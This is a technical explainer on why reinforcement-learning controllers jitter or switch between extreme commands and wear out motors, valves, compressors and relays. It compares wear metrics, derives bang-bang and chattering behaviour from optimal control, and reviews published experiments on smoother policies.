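# Reinforcement-learning controllers that wear out their actuators

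## Learned controllers, actuators and how to measure jitter and wear

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, a numerical reward scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the controller so that later actions score higher. Researchers have used it to fly drones, make robots walk, and run heating systems and chemical processes, often in simulation and sometimes on real hardware.

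Controllers trained with reinforcement learning often work their actuators (the devices that carry out commands, such as motors, valves, dampers and compressors) harder than the task requires. A controller may send a stream of small, rapid corrections, or jump between full on and full off, where a gentler signal would do. Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024) warn in *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* that such oscillation can damage actuators and other hardware. Even without a fault or an attacker, hardware can wear out early when every command is within the limits set by the plant's designers, because wear depends on the cumulative effect of the commands over weeks and months.

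### The control loop

A feedback controller works in a loop. A sensor measures the plant, which is whatever the controller regulates, such as a room, a tank or a drone. The controller turns the measurement into a command, the actuator carries it out, the plant responds, and the sensor measures again. A digital controller repeats this at a fixed rate, from once every few minutes in some buildings to hundreds of times a second on a robot. The time between one command and the next is the control interval. Disturbances such as a gust of wind or an open door push the plant away from its target, and every measurement contains some noise.

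In industry the controller is usually a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). *Improving Actuator Wearing Using Noise Filtering* (2022) puts its share at 95 per cent of the controls in the process industry. A PID controller works from the error e, the gap between the measurement and a target value called the setpoint, and computes the command u as

u = K · ( e + (1/τ_I) · ∫ e dt + τ_D · de/dt )

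where K, τ_I and τ_D are tuning constants. The three terms respond to the present error, to error that has persisted, and to the speed at which the error changes. The derivative term can improve control, but, as Skogestad and Grimholt (2012), in *The SIMC Method for Smooth PID Controller Tuning*, point out, it also increases the use of the input and the sensitivity to noise. Noise changes quickly, so its derivative is large even when the noise itself is small. Garpinger and Hägglund, in *Robust PID Design with Adjustable Control Signal Noise Reduction*, report that engineers generally leave the derivative part switched off for this reason, since fast, high-amplitude changes in the control signal wear out valves and similar equipment that is typically very expensive to replace. Controllers that overwork their actuators are therefore an old problem, and much of the vocabulary for measuring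 it comes from process control.

Reinforcement learning replaces the PID formula with a policy: a trained function, usually a neural network, that turns each observation into a command. Spielberg, Tulsyan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control*, translate the field's terms for engineers. The "agent" is the controller and the "environment" is the plant. At each time step t the agent observes the state s_t, issues the action a_t, and one step later receives a reward r_t, a single number that scores how well it did. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, a discounted sum of all rewards from that moment on:

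R_t = r_t + γ · r_(t+1) + γ² · r_(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. For a robot that issues 100 commands a second with γ = 0.99, a reward one second away has a weight of about 0.37, and a reward ten seconds away about 0.00004. A gearbox failure a thousand hours away therefore has practically no weight. Training also usually runs in a simulator that models motion but not wear.

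Many algorithms train a critic alongside the policy. The critic estimates future reward for each combination of observation and command, and the algorithm improves the policy by shifting its commands towards those with higher estimates.

*Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) points out that no part of the standard training formulation accounts for smoothness, so someone has to add it. Suppose the reward for a water tank depends only on the water level. The tank is large and the level responds slowly, so a valve that stays half open and a valve that moves rapidly back and forth between 45 and 55 per cent open produce almost the same level and almost the same reward.

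A policy can command the actuator directly, or it can choose a setpoint and leave a conventional controller to track it. Mysore and colleagues used direct control in their drone experiments, where the network received the rotation rates that a pilot asked for and drove the motors to achieve them. The quadruped robot used by Christmann and colleagues tracks setpoints with a PD controller (PID without the integral term), which has a stiffness gain and a damping gain. In a building, a policy might choose the supply air temperature while an existing PID loop moves the valve.

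The extra layer helps against some jitter but not all. A PID loop cannot follow a setpoint that changes much faster than the plant responds, so the plant barely moves, but the controller still passes the jitter on to the actuator. With the formula above, a setpoint jump of size Δ makes the proportional term jump by K · Δ at once, and the derivative term adds a spike unless the designer excludes the setpoint from it, as Skogestad and Grimholt do. *Improving Actuator Wearing Using Noise Filtering* describes a related problem in cascades, where one controller supplies another with its setpoint: noise can enter the inner loop through the setpoint, where a filter on the measurement has no effect on it. A learned policy that issues setpoints acts as the outer controller in such a cascade.

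### Jitter, bang-bang control, chattering and the operating envelope

Jitter means fast, repeated changes in the command that the task does not need. A drone needs quick corrections in gusty wind, but the same signal in still air would be jitter. A formula applied to the command alone therefore cannot distinguish jitter from necessary corrections.

Bang-bang control uses only the extreme values of the command, such as full on and full off. An ordinary thermostat works this way, and a single-speed compressor can only be controlled this way. Bang-bang control need not involve jitter. A heater that switches on in the morning and off at night changes only twice a day. Problems arise when the controller switches too often. For example, if a thermostat turns the heating on whenever the room is below 20 degrees and off whenever it is above, then near 20 degrees even a tiny temperature change or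 sensor noise triggers a switch. The usual fix is hysteresis, a gap between the two thresholds, such as on at 19.5 and off at 20.5.

Chattering is switching that speeds up until only the control interval or the hardware limits it. A chattering controller with a one-second interval can switch every second. Control Guru uses "chatter" more loosely for the trembling of a valve when derivative action amplifies measurement noise, which is jitter in the sense above.

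The operating envelope is the set of commands that the plant's limits permit. These limits usually bound the command's value and its rate of change. Emerson's *Instruction Manual DVC6200 Digital Valve Controller* (2024), for a device that positions industrial valves, lists travel limits, which bound the valve's position, and minimum opening and closing times, which bound its speed.

A controller can move an actuator a great deal without leaving such an envelope. Suppose a valve needs at least ten seconds to open or close fully, so its speed limit is 10 per cent of its range per second. A controller that drives it back and forth between 45 and 55 per cent at that speed never breaks the position or speed limit. Yet the valve reverses once a second, or 86,400 times a day, and travels 8,640 times its full range each day, the same distance as 4,320 complete open-and-close cycles. The speed limit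 caps the distance travelled per second, but it doesn't cap the total distance or the number of reversals, since smaller swings at the same speed reverse more often.

### How activity becomes wear

A command that keeps changing makes motors, control valves, compressors and relays fail in different ways, so the quantity to measure is different for each.

In an electric motor, the most immediate effect is heat. Torque requires current, and the heat in the windings grows with the square of the current. A motor that speeds up and slows down many times a second draws current for every change of speed, even if the shaft ends up where it began. Mysore and colleagues report that on their drone, high-frequency oscillation in the control signal from an earlier learned controller could overheat the motors or make the aircraft unflyable, and that the higher power draw shortened flight time. Heat also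 ages the insulation on the windings. By a rule of thumb among motor engineers, every ten degrees of extra temperature halves the insulation's life. Starting a motor from rest heats it in the same way. FS-Elliott, a maker of air compressors, notes that every start heats the windings, stator and rotor, and that a motor needs time to cool between hot starts.

Fluctuating load damages the gears behind the motor. Each change of torque bends the teeth a little, and when the torque changes sign, the teeth cross the small gap between them, the backlash, and strike on the opposite face. Repeated bending can start a crack at the root of a tooth and then lengthen it, even if no single bend does visible harm. This is called fatigue, and the standard description is a power law in which the number of cycles N that a part survives at load amplitude S is roughly C / S^m, where C and m depend on the material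 and the shape of the part. The exponent m is about 3 for welded steel joints, so doubling the load cuts their life to about an eighth, and it is higher for many smooth machined parts.

For sliding surfaces, the textbook model of wear is Archard's equation, which makes the volume of lost material proportional to the load and the sliding distance. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Health Aware Control Strategy* (Jha, Weber and colleagues, 2020) uses a simplified version for the shaft of a simulated motor, in which wear grows at a rate proportional to shaft speed. A constant input of 10 volts, the top of the permitted 0 to 10 volt range, brought the shaft to its failure level after about 3.4 simulated seconds. The numbers are artificial because the researchers chose the parameters for convenience, but the simulated shaft failed under steady full power, without any jitter.

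A control valve's stem slides through packing, a ring of soft material that keeps fluid from leaking out along the stem, and rubs against it with every movement. According to Processing Magazine's *Valve Diagnostics in the Digital Age*, the life of the packing relates closely to the total distance the stem travels against it, and maintenance falls due after a certain distance, however long the valve takes to cover it. A product manager at Rotork wrote the article, and Rotork sells actuators that log this distance, so he had a commercial reason to favour it as a measure. However, Valve World Americas' *Adaptive Tuning* also links stem movement to packing wear, quoting a practitioner who blames unintended valve oscillation for accelerating it.

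Emerson's *Fisher Control Valves for High-Cycle Applications* says that gas-purification plants, where valves stroke more than 60,000 times a year, are very abusive on valve assemblies. The valve in the calculation above, swinging by a tenth of its range within its permitted limits, would travel as far in two weeks as it would in 60,000 full cycles.

Movement is only one cause of damage to a valve's seat, the surface against which it closes. Processing Magazine explains that some designs can suffer seat damage if the valve stays within the first 5 per cent of its travel for long periods. Power Magazine's *Proper Valve Trim Extends Life of Boiler Feedwater Valves* lists frequent cycling as one cause of premature failure, along with seat leakage, cavitation (the collapse of vapour bubbles in the liquid) and particles in the flow. Emerson's 2019 repost of the article compares the effect of fine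 particles on the plug and seat to grit blasting. A controller that held the valve still and barely open in a dirty stream could ruin the seat even though it would score very well on measures of movement.

Compressors wear mainly when they start, because the motor heats up and lubrication suffers. *Ice Breaker* (Marchese, 2012) explains how a refrigeration compressor loses lubrication. At each start, the crankcase pressure drops quickly, the mixture of oil and refrigerant flashes into foam and vapour, and the compressor pumps much of its oil out into the pipes. The oil returns only by travelling round the whole circuit with the refrigerant, which requires the compressor to keep running. If the compressor stops too soon and restarts, it pumps out more oil before the first lot has returned, and the bearings run short of lubrication.

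Manufacturers therefore limit the starts. Danfoss' *Operating conditions* allows no more than 12 an hour, because more starts shorten the life of the motor and compressor. It also requires each run to last at least two minutes for motor cooling and oil return. Another Danfoss manual specifies that 12 is the maximum in any hour, not an average. Bitzer's *Cycling rate and minimum running times* sets a longer minimum run of five minutes. It allows up to 12 starts an hour with a frequency inverter, which brings the motor up to speed without extra thermal load, and a maximum of 4 to 8 with other starting methods. For its reciprocating compressors on a frequency inverter, Bitzer's limit is 6 or 12 an hour, depending on the refrigerant and the series. Unlike a bound on value or rate, these limits restrict a total over time. Including one in a plant's envelope gives some protection against a policy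 that switches too often.

A relay is a switch that uses a small current to turn a larger one on or off. Controllers commonly switch compressors, pumps and heaters through relays or larger versions called contactors. When the contacts separate under load, current briefly continues across the gap as an arc, which melts and vaporises a little metal. The contacts can also bounce as they close, and each bounce may cause another arc. The surfaces become pitted, and eventually the contacts fail to conduct or weld together. The damage per operation depends on the current during switching, which is particularly high when a motor starts. Data sheets rate relays by number of operations, often around a hundred thousand under full load. A chattering controller that operated such a relay once a second would reach that number in 28 hours.

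### What each measure counts

Travel is the total distance that a command or actuator moves. For a digital signal, it is the sum of the absolute differences between consecutive values, which *Improving Actuator Wearing Using Noise Filtering* uses as its main indicator of valve wear. Skogestad, in *Simple analytic rules for model reduction and PID controller tuning*, uses the continuous version, the total variation TV(u) = ∫ |du/dt| dt, as a measure of input quality that should be small. Travel suits valve packing well, since the packing rubs for as long as the stem moves. It suits other parts badly because it ignores how the distance is divided, so one jump from closed to open has the same travel as a hundred steps of 1 per cent. Larsson and Hägglund, in *Control Signal Constraints and Filter Order Selection for PI and PID Controllers*, instead limit the difference between consecutive samples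 because large differences may harm actuators. Travel also includes the movement that the task requires.

Counting reversals, or changes in the direction of movement, suits parts that are damaged at the turn, such as gear teeth crossing their backlash. The count ignores size, so a tremor of 0.1 per cent counts as much as a full stroke. Reversals and travel can also change by different amounts, so reporting only one can give a different impression of a filter than reporting the other. In one simulated plant in *Improving Actuator Wearing Using Noise Filtering*, a filter that made control about 2 per cent worse cut valve travel by 70 to 80 per cent but reversals by only 25 to 30 per cent.

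Counters on real valves also need a threshold, or they would register every flicker of the position sensor. The device in Emerson's manual sets a deadband around a reference position. It adds a cycle to its count, and the distance to its travel total, only when the valve leaves the deadband and then reverses. The manual illustrates a deadband of 10 per cent, 5 on each side. The Bürkert valve controller in ManualsLib's *Specifying interval for the output of messages* registers a change of direction once the piston has moved by at least 1 per cent. A valve that oscillates by 2 per cent either side of a fixed point would therefore add nothing to the Emerson device's totals at the illustrated setting, but would raise the Bürkert count at every reversal. Because a wide deadband hides small, persistent jitter, comparing reversal counts from two plants means little without knowing the thresholds.

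Starts per hour is the natural measure for compressors, and it is easy to log. But it counts all starts equally, even though Bitzer sets separate limits for inverters and other starting methods. It also leaves out the length of each run, on which oil return depends, and an hourly average can hide a burst of starts. Trane's *What can be done to help with short cycling of compressors?* describes a cruder but broader figure, a "wear number" that certain chillers use to regulate the running time of their compressors. It adds the number of starts to the number of hours run, so one start counts as much as an hour of operation. This is a wear proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for physical wear. It is convenient, but the formula's equal weighting of starts and hours is not based on measurements of a bearing.

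The smoothness score, Sm, is the usual measure in research on learned controllers. Mysore and colleagues introduced it together with CAPS, their method for training smoother policies. The calculation starts with a Fourier transform, which breaks the command signal into sine waves of different frequencies. Each wave has a frequency f_i and an amplitude M_i, and the score is

Sm = (2 / (n · f_s)) · Σ M_i · f_i

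where n is the number of frequency components and f_s the sampling frequency, the number of commands a second. Multiplication by f_i makes fast components count for more than slow ones of the same amplitude. Earlier work had looked for peaks in the spectrum, but the signals from neural networks often had energy spread over many frequencies without a distinct peak, and a sum over the whole spectrum captures that. A lower score means a smoother command.

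Mysore and colleagues say only that a high score is "typically predictive of more expensive actuation", and they warn that scores from different control problems are not necessarily comparable. Christmann and colleagues repeat the warning but say that what counts as a good score does not depend on the policy's control frequency. That is true only if frequency is expressed as a fraction of the sampling rate. The formula divides by the sampling rate, f_s, so a 10 Hz oscillation of fixed amplitude scores lower at 1,000 commands a second than at 500, even though the gears go through ten cycles a second in both cases.

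Fatigue damage comes closest to a physical quantity. If a part survives C / S^m cycles at amplitude S, each cycle uses up S^m / C of its life, and engineers usually add these fractions. Damage is then proportional to the number of cycles times the amplitude to the power m. For irregular signals, engineers first break the load history into cycles of different sizes. The measure's weakness is that it requires knowing m and the load on the part itself. It also covers only fatigue, so it leaves out hot windings, dry bearings and burnt contacts.

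Every measure computed from the command is also limited because the actuator may not follow the command. *Improving Actuator Wearing Using Noise Filtering* assumes an ideal actuator that follows the command exactly. The engineers interviewed in Control Global's *Data integrity series* call that a common mistake and give the example of an operator who overtightens a valve's packing to stop a leak, which increases friction and makes the stem stick. A sticking stem can stay still through several small changes in the command and then jump. A heavy motor smooths out fast commands, so its shaft moves less than the signal does, but its windings may still carry the current.

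### Two signals with the same smoothness score

Two sine waves, each sampled 1,000 times a second, show how much the measures can differ. Signal A is smaller and faster, with an amplitude of 0.1 and a frequency of 100 Hz. Signal B has an amplitude of 1 and a frequency of 10 Hz.

For the smoothness score, each signal has only one nonzero frequency component, and M · f is 0.1 × 100 = 10 for A and 1 × 10 = 10 for B. Over a one-second record with 500 frequency components, both score 2 / (500 × 1,000) × 10 = 0.00004. A sine wave travels four times its amplitude in each cycle, so travel is also equal, at 4 × 0.1 × 100 = 40 units a second for A and 4 × 1 × 10 = 40 for B. Each cycle has two reversals, so A has 200 a second and B has 20. Fatigue damage at m = 3 is proportional to 100 × 0.1³ = 0.1 for A and 10 × 1³ = 10 for B.

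| Measure, per second | Signal A (0.1 at 100 Hz) | Signal B (1 at 10 Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness score (Sm) | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
| Travel | 40 | 40 |
| Reversals | 200 | 20 |
| Fatigue damage at m = 3 (relative) | 0.1 | 10 |

B does a hundred times as much fatigue damage as A, even though A has ten times as many reversals. Sm and travel agree because, for a single sine wave, both are proportional to amplitude times frequency. The fatigue formula gives the same result when m is 1. For larger m, the ratio of B's damage to A's is 10^(m−1), so at m = 5 B does 10,000 times as much damage as A, while their smoothness scores are still equal.

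A smoothness score can show that one policy's commands are smoother than another's on the same task at the same sampling rate. Smoother commands often cause less wear, but the score doesn't measure wear directly. A policy could improve its score by removing a small, fast tremor while keeping the large, slow swings that do most of the damage to a gear.

The fatigue figures are based on the assumption that the load on the part is proportional to the command, as it is when the command sets a motor's torque. If the two signals were instead position commands, and a motor followed them exactly while turning a heavy wheel, the torque would have to grow with the amplitude times the square of the frequency. A would then need ten times the torque of B, produce a hundred times the heat in the windings and do more damage to the gears. A real motor probably couldn't fully follow the 100 Hz command, which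 would shrink the difference by an amount that depends on the motor. The smoothness score of the commands is 0.00004 in every case.

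## Why switching between extremes can be the best-scoring policy

Standard rewards leave out wear, so they don't discourage it. On many tasks they also favour driving the actuator hard, because the best possible score requires full commands. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues observed that policies trained only on task reward often switch between extreme commands at high frequency. They added that such policies may maximise the reward even though they wear out real machines. The explanation comes from optimal control, the mathematics of steering a known system as well as possible, and dates from the 1950s and 1960s.

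### The maximum principle and three action costs

Take a system with state s, such as a set of positions and speeds, and one command a that ranges from −1 (full reverse) to +1 (full forward). Suppose the command enters the dynamics linearly:

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s) · a

Here f describes how the system moves by itself and g how strongly the command pushes it. Robots with torque-controlled motors have this form, since acceleration changes in proportion to torque. The controller earns a reward r(s) that depends on the state, pays a cost c(a) for the command, and tries to maximise the total:

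∫ ( r(s) − c(a) ) dt

The best command depends on its later consequences as well as on the immediate reward. The Hamiltonian combines both in one number:

H = r(s) − c(a) + p · ( f(s) + g(s) · a )

The costate p acts as a price for the state. It is the amount of future reward that the controller would gain from a small shift in the state, so the last term is the value of the change now under way. By the maximum principle of the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin, the command on an optimal path gives H the largest value that any permitted command could give it at that moment. Since r(s) and p · f(s) are the same for every command, the best command is the one that maximises

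σ · a − c(a), where σ = p · g(s)

The switching function σ measures how much future reward one unit of command brings. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) works out the result for three common costs.

| Action cost c(a) | Best command | Type of control |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 if σ is positive, −1 if σ is negative | Bang-bang |
| Absolute value of a | +1 if σ is above 1, −1 if σ is below −1, otherwise 0 | Full on, off or full reverse |
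| a² | σ/2, cut off at −1 and +1 | Generally intermediate |

Without an action cost, σ · a is a straight line in a, so it is highest at one end of the interval, even when the slope is tiny. If one unit of command adds only a millionth of a point of future reward, the best command is still +1.

A penalty on the absolute value of a consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero, so it adds "off" as a third option but nothing in between. Similarly, if a heater's output ranges from off to full and the reward subtracts a fixed amount k for each unit of heat, the best command maximises (σ − k) · a, which again means fully on or fully off. Penalising energy use in this way can make a building's policy heat less, but it doesn't make a half-open valve better than switching.

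A squared cost bends the line into a curve whose peak can lie anywhere between the limits. With a cost of k · a², the best command is σ/(2k) until |σ| reaches 2k, beyond which the command stays at a limit. If k is small, the result is therefore close to bang-bang control, with a steep ramp between the limits instead of a jump.

To see how often the command switches, consider a frictionless cart with position x and speed v, whose acceleration equals the command a. It has to travel 1 metre and stop at the target, and its reward is −1 for every second that this takes. The Hamiltonian is

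H = −1 + p₁ · v + p₂ · a

so the switching function is p₂. Each costate changes at a rate equal to minus the derivative of H with respect to its state. That makes p₁ constant and p₂ a straight line in time, and a straight line crosses zero at most once. With a top acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the best plan is full acceleration for one second and full braking for one second. At half the thrust, the trip would take 2.8 seconds. Either way, the command switches only once per trip.

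### Singular arcs and chattering

Far more switching can arise where σ is zero. If σ is zero for only an instant, the path is unaffected. If it stays at zero for a stretch of time, called a singular arc, H no longer depends on the command, and the condition above doesn't determine the best one. The best command on a singular arc is often an intermediate one. For example, when the level in a water tank is exactly right, changing the inflow wouldn't improve the reward, and a steady, half-open valve can hold the level there.

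The difficulty is how to get onto the arc. The classic example is Fuller's problem, which Caponigro, Ghezzi and colleagues (2013), in *Regularization of chattering phenomena via bounded variation controls*, use to introduce chattering. The cart is the same, but instead of minimising its travel time, the controller minimises the squared distance from the target, added up over time. Now

H = −x² + p₁ · v + p₂ · a

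and the costates change at the rates dp₁/dt = 2x and dp₂/dt = −p₁. The second, third and fourth derivatives of p₂ are therefore −2x, −2v and −2a. On a singular arc p₂ and all its derivatives are zero, which means that x, v and a are zero too: the cart rests at the target with its motor off. Chachuat (2009), in *Problem Set #11 (with Solutions)*, sets the same problem as an exercise and classifies the arc as second order, because it takes four derivatives, two for each order, before the command appears.

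Suppose the cart could reach this arc at time T with one last stretch of constant full command. Then p₂ and its first three derivatives would all be zero at T, and working backwards from there gives

p₂(t) = −a · (T − t)⁴ / 12

This has the opposite sign to a, but the maximum principle requires the same sign. The optimal command therefore cannot have a last stretch of full command. It switches infinitely many times before T, and each stretch is about 0.24 times as long as the one before. According to *Finsler and sub-Finsler geodesics with chattering* (2025), every optimal path in Fuller's problem does this, except the one that starts at the target and stays there.

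Chattering also occurs in other optimal control problems, and Caponigro and colleagues call it common. *Geometric Optimal Control and Applications to Aerospace* (2017) states that full commands can never connect directly to a singular arc of higher order and must chatter as they approach it. It adds that such cases are not rare in astronautics, robotics and economics.

However, the later switches barely improve the score. Because the acceleration is fixed, distance scales with the square of the time between switches, and squared distance summed over time scales with the fifth power. The total still to accumulate therefore falls by a factor of about 1,200 from one switch to the next, so a controller that stopped after a few switches would score almost as well as the optimal one. Caponigro and colleagues proved more generally that, for a broad class of problems, a small penalty on the command's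 total variation (its travel) removes the chattering, and that the result approaches the original optimum as the penalty shrinks.

The control interval also cuts the sequence short. If the first stretch lasts 1 second, the next three last about 0.24, 0.06 and 0.014 seconds. With a control interval of 0.01 seconds, the one after that would be too short to carry out. *Chattering Phenomena in Time-Optimal Control for High-Order Chain-of-Integrator Systems* (2024) resamples a chattering optimum at a control period of 0.005 and obtains a command with finite total variation, which real equipment can execute.

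The cart's behaviour near the target then depends on which commands the controller can choose. If zero is available, the cart can stop close to the target and stay there, but with only +1 and −1 the controller has to keep switching for as long as it runs, possibly at every step. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) gives the example of a quadrotor that flies along the centre line of a narrow gate and may keep jumping between maximum and minimum thrust. Its proposed remedy is to let the controller choose the midpoint as well.

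The derivation is also weaker when each command is held for a finite interval. If the ideal moment to switch falls halfway through an interval, an intermediate command can do better than either extreme. Seyde and colleagues acknowledge that the maximum principle doesn't carry over to discrete time without extra assumptions, but they consider their intervals short enough for it to hold approximately, at 40 to 100 commands a second. They also write that chattering doesn't appear in their discrete-time setting, which is true if chattering means infinitely many switches, but the controller can still switch at every step.

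### Two-valued policies on simulated robots

To explain why trained policies so often output commands at the limits of their range, Seyde and colleagues used eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated machines. Two tasks are to swing up a pole on a cart, one is to spin an object with a robotic finger, and the other five are to walk or run with bodies ranging from a two-legged walker to a dog and a humanoid. Only the humanoid task and one of the cart-pole tasks include an action cost in their standard reward, so the theory predicts bang-bang control, apart from singular arcs, on the other six.

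An ordinary policy for such tasks produces a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, for each motor and draws the command from it. The researchers replaced the bell curve with a weighted coin toss, or Bernoulli distribution, between the two limits. They made this change in four algorithms that learn in different ways. PPO learns only from data that its current policy has just collected, while SAC and MPO also reuse older data. DreamerV2 works from camera images and trains its policy inside a learned model of the environment.

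On most tasks the two-valued policies scored about as well as the Gaussian ones, and sometimes better. In the cart-pole task with a penalty on actions, however, the two-valued policy swung the pole up and balanced it but kept incurring the penalty for full commands because it had no smaller ones. With SAC, the two-valued policies did worse across the cart-pole tasks. The researchers attribute this to SAC's target for randomness, which has a different scale for two-valued policies than for Gaussian ones and could make the policy settle too early. DreamerV2 did poorly on the finger task with a two-valued policy, but it also had some difficulty there with a Gaussian one.

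Seyde and colleagues took trained Gaussian MPO policies, which were free to choose intermediate commands, and sorted their commands over 1,000 steps into 11 bins. On the finger, walker and quadruped tasks, the policies mostly used the outermost bins. On the cart-pole task with an action cost, they used full commands to swing the pole up and commands near zero to balance it, as the formula for a squared cost suggests. The humanoid policies varied between joints and between training runs. But a histogram leaves out the order of the commands. A motor that runs forward for five seconds and backward for five has the same histogram as one that reverses at every step, although their gears would wear very differently.

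A two-valued policy could also score well because full commands explore more of the environment during training. To separate this effect from that of the policy's final behaviour, Seyde and colleagues trained student policies to imitate finished Gaussian teachers, so the students didn't have to explore. The two-valued student, which learned from the teacher's commands rounded to the nearest limit, performed about as well as a Gaussian student on every task except the humanoid. The researchers conclude that the teachers were already using bang-bang control. The test supports a somewhat weaker conclusion, that any intermediate commands the teachers used made little difference to the score. If a robot's mass averages out fast changes, a student that rounds a half command to full at one moment and to the opposite limit at the next might follow much the same path as its teacher.

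The two-valued policies also did about as well as the Gaussian ones in robustness tests. The researchers trained both kinds on versions of the cart-pole, walker and quadruped with changed masses, body shapes, friction or damping. They then disturbed the trained policies by lowering the control frequency to between a tenth and a quarter of its original value, adding sensor noise, delaying observations by six steps, and freezing or dropping sensor readings for five steps at a time. At least in simulation, the results counter the worry that full commands make a robot overshoot when its sensors are imperfect. But the tests measured only the task score, and none of the disturbances represented a worn gear or a hot winding.

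### Action costs and exploration

If bang-bang control is optimal because commands carry no penalty, the natural response is to penalize them. Seyde and colleagues first checked the theory on a simulated pendulum, where they could compute the optimal policy almost exactly. The three action penalties produced the three types of control in the table. However, the optimal form of control isn't always the easiest to learn. With a penalty on the command's absolute value, the best policy used full on, off and full reverse, but a Gaussian policy learned much faster than one restricted to those three commands.

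On the walker and quadruped, the researchers penalized the square of the command, the difference between consecutive commands, or both. The Gaussian policies' commands became smaller and changed more gradually. But the gaits were only slightly more robust to disturbances, and the quadruped scored lower on the original reward.

The penalties did far more harm when rewards were sparse. The researchers changed the tasks so that the policy received no reward until it was already doing well. On the walker and quadruped, for example, they set every reward below half the maximum to zero. They then added a squared action penalty, averaged over the motors, with a weight of 0.5. Neither the Gaussian policy nor the one that could choose full on, off or full reverse solved these tasks. Both learned to keep their commands small, and their returns settled at zero.

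Early in training, before the policy has received any reward, every movement incurs a penalty and appears to achieve nothing, so standing still is the best option it has found. A two-valued policy can't stand still because its squared commands always equal 1. It incurs a penalty of 0.5 at every step whatever it does, so the penalty has no influence on its choices. It kept exploring and solved the tasks, but continued to incur the full penalty afterwards. An action penalty can therefore remove the incentive for extreme commands, but if it applies from the start, it can also prevent the policy from learning the task.

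*Growing Q-Networks* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2024) followed this up with a method that starts with two command values per motor and adds finer ones during training, up to nine in most of their experiments. On Control Suite tasks with action costs, the method combined the early exploration of coarse commands with smoother control at the end. A larger action cost made the commands noticeably smoother with only a minor loss on the original task. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) starts from the same two-valued result and adds finer commands only where the learned value estimates suggest they would help.

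### Other reasons for commands at the limits

More recent work makes it harder to infer from a histogram that extreme commands are optimal. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, used PPO to train a simulated pair of legs with 80 muscles to walk. With a common set-up, 89 per cent of the muscle commands were within 5 per cent of a limit. Part of the cause was the entropy bonus, a reward for randomness that many PPO implementations add so that the policy keeps exploring. The policy draws a number from an unbounded bell curve, and a further step squeezes it into the permitted range. If the algorithm measures randomness before the squeeze, it rewards widening the bell curve even when most draws end up at the limits. If it measures randomness after the squeeze, a pile-up at the limits counts as less random, so the bonus pulls commands inwards.

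He and colleagues trained three otherwise identical sets of policies with a smooth squashing function, three runs each. They repeated the experiment on a simulated dog that has to stand.

| Entropy bonus | Walking: commands near a limit | Walking: return | Dog: commands near a limit | Dog: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured before the squeeze | 71% | 13,829 | 46% | 470 |
| None | 30% | 16,011 | 24% | 464 |
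| Measured after the squeeze | 19% | 15,539 | 5% | 594 |

The tasks and their rewards were the same in all three conditions, so the optimal policy was the same too. Yet the share of commands near a limit varied almost fourfold on the walking task and about ninefold on the dog task, and the most extreme policies didn't score best on either. He and colleagues treat the differences in return on the dog task as descriptive because they had only three runs per condition. Their results show that a policy's commands can cluster near the limits because of how the algorithm rewards exploration. They don't refute the earlier study, whose histograms came from MPO and so need a different explanation.

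The tasks may also matter. The walking task rewarded following a recorded human gait, and the dog task rewarded standing. Once a body follows its reference exactly or stands still in the right posture, it may be on a singular arc, where intermediate commands are optimal. Running as fast as possible has no such target state to maintain.

In *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, Shamass (2026) tested a cart like the one above, which must reach its target in the shortest time. In theory, intermediate commands are never optimal for this task. Ordinary SAC nevertheless needed only about 4 per cent more steps than a hand-built controller that switched at the right moment (31.6 on average, against 30.3), even though less than a third of SAC's commands exceeded 90 per cent of full thrust. Shamass then changed the training to push the policy harder towards the limits. The new policy used near-full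 thrust in 99 per cent of steps but reached the target in only 2 per cent of runs, because it no longer switched at the right time. This is one researcher's test on a very simple system, though he ran it with ten random seeds.

### How mass hides switching from the score

Even where bang-bang control scores best, the score measures the body's motion, which is smoothed by its mass. Seyde and colleagues suggest that their two-valued policies may be robust because the robot's dynamics act as a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones.

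As a rough example, suppose a motor accelerates a cart at 10 metres per second squared and reverses its full force at each of 100 steps a second. The cart's velocity varies by 0.1 metres per second and its position by only a quarter of a millimetre, so a reward based on position would hardly change. But the motor's gears go through 4.3 million full load cycles a day. Seyde and colleagues warn that such policies can damage real systems, and that return alone is not a sufficient measure for comparing algorithms.

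The amount of filtering depends on what the policy commands. *Growing Q-Networks* notes that acceleration commands are smoothed more than speed commands. In the paper's experiments on a simulated robot arm with speed commands, abrupt switching affected the score. Two-valued control worked poorly, and the policies performed well only after finer commands became available.

Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained a policy to swing up a pendulum by driving a cart with a motor that accepted up to 10 volts in either direction. The reward included a small penalty on the squared action. This penalty was 1 point per step at full voltage, while the penalty for leaving the pendulum hanging was 10. The policy worked in simulation, but on the laboratory cart it switched the motor from −6.5 to +9.1 volts within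 0.02 seconds. The cart slipped as it changed direction, and a plastic wheel broke less than two seconds into the run.

Xu and Tran describe the rapid oscillation as in some sense closer to the mathematical optimum, and they note that short time steps can make it faster. But they also suspected that sensor noise and model errors contributed, and when they added noise to the simulation, the policy switched violently there too. The experiment doesn't show how much of the switching was optimal and how much was a useless reaction to noise.

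## Why trained networks jitter where a smooth action would score as well

Much of the jitter in trained policies doesn't raise the score, whereas switching between extremes can. A smoother policy scores as well or better on the same task. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared ordinary and smoothed policies on five simulated tasks, including a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". They trained both kinds with PPO and with SAC, ten runs each, and added CATS, a penalty on command changes between consecutive states, to the smoothed ones. None of the observations contained noise.

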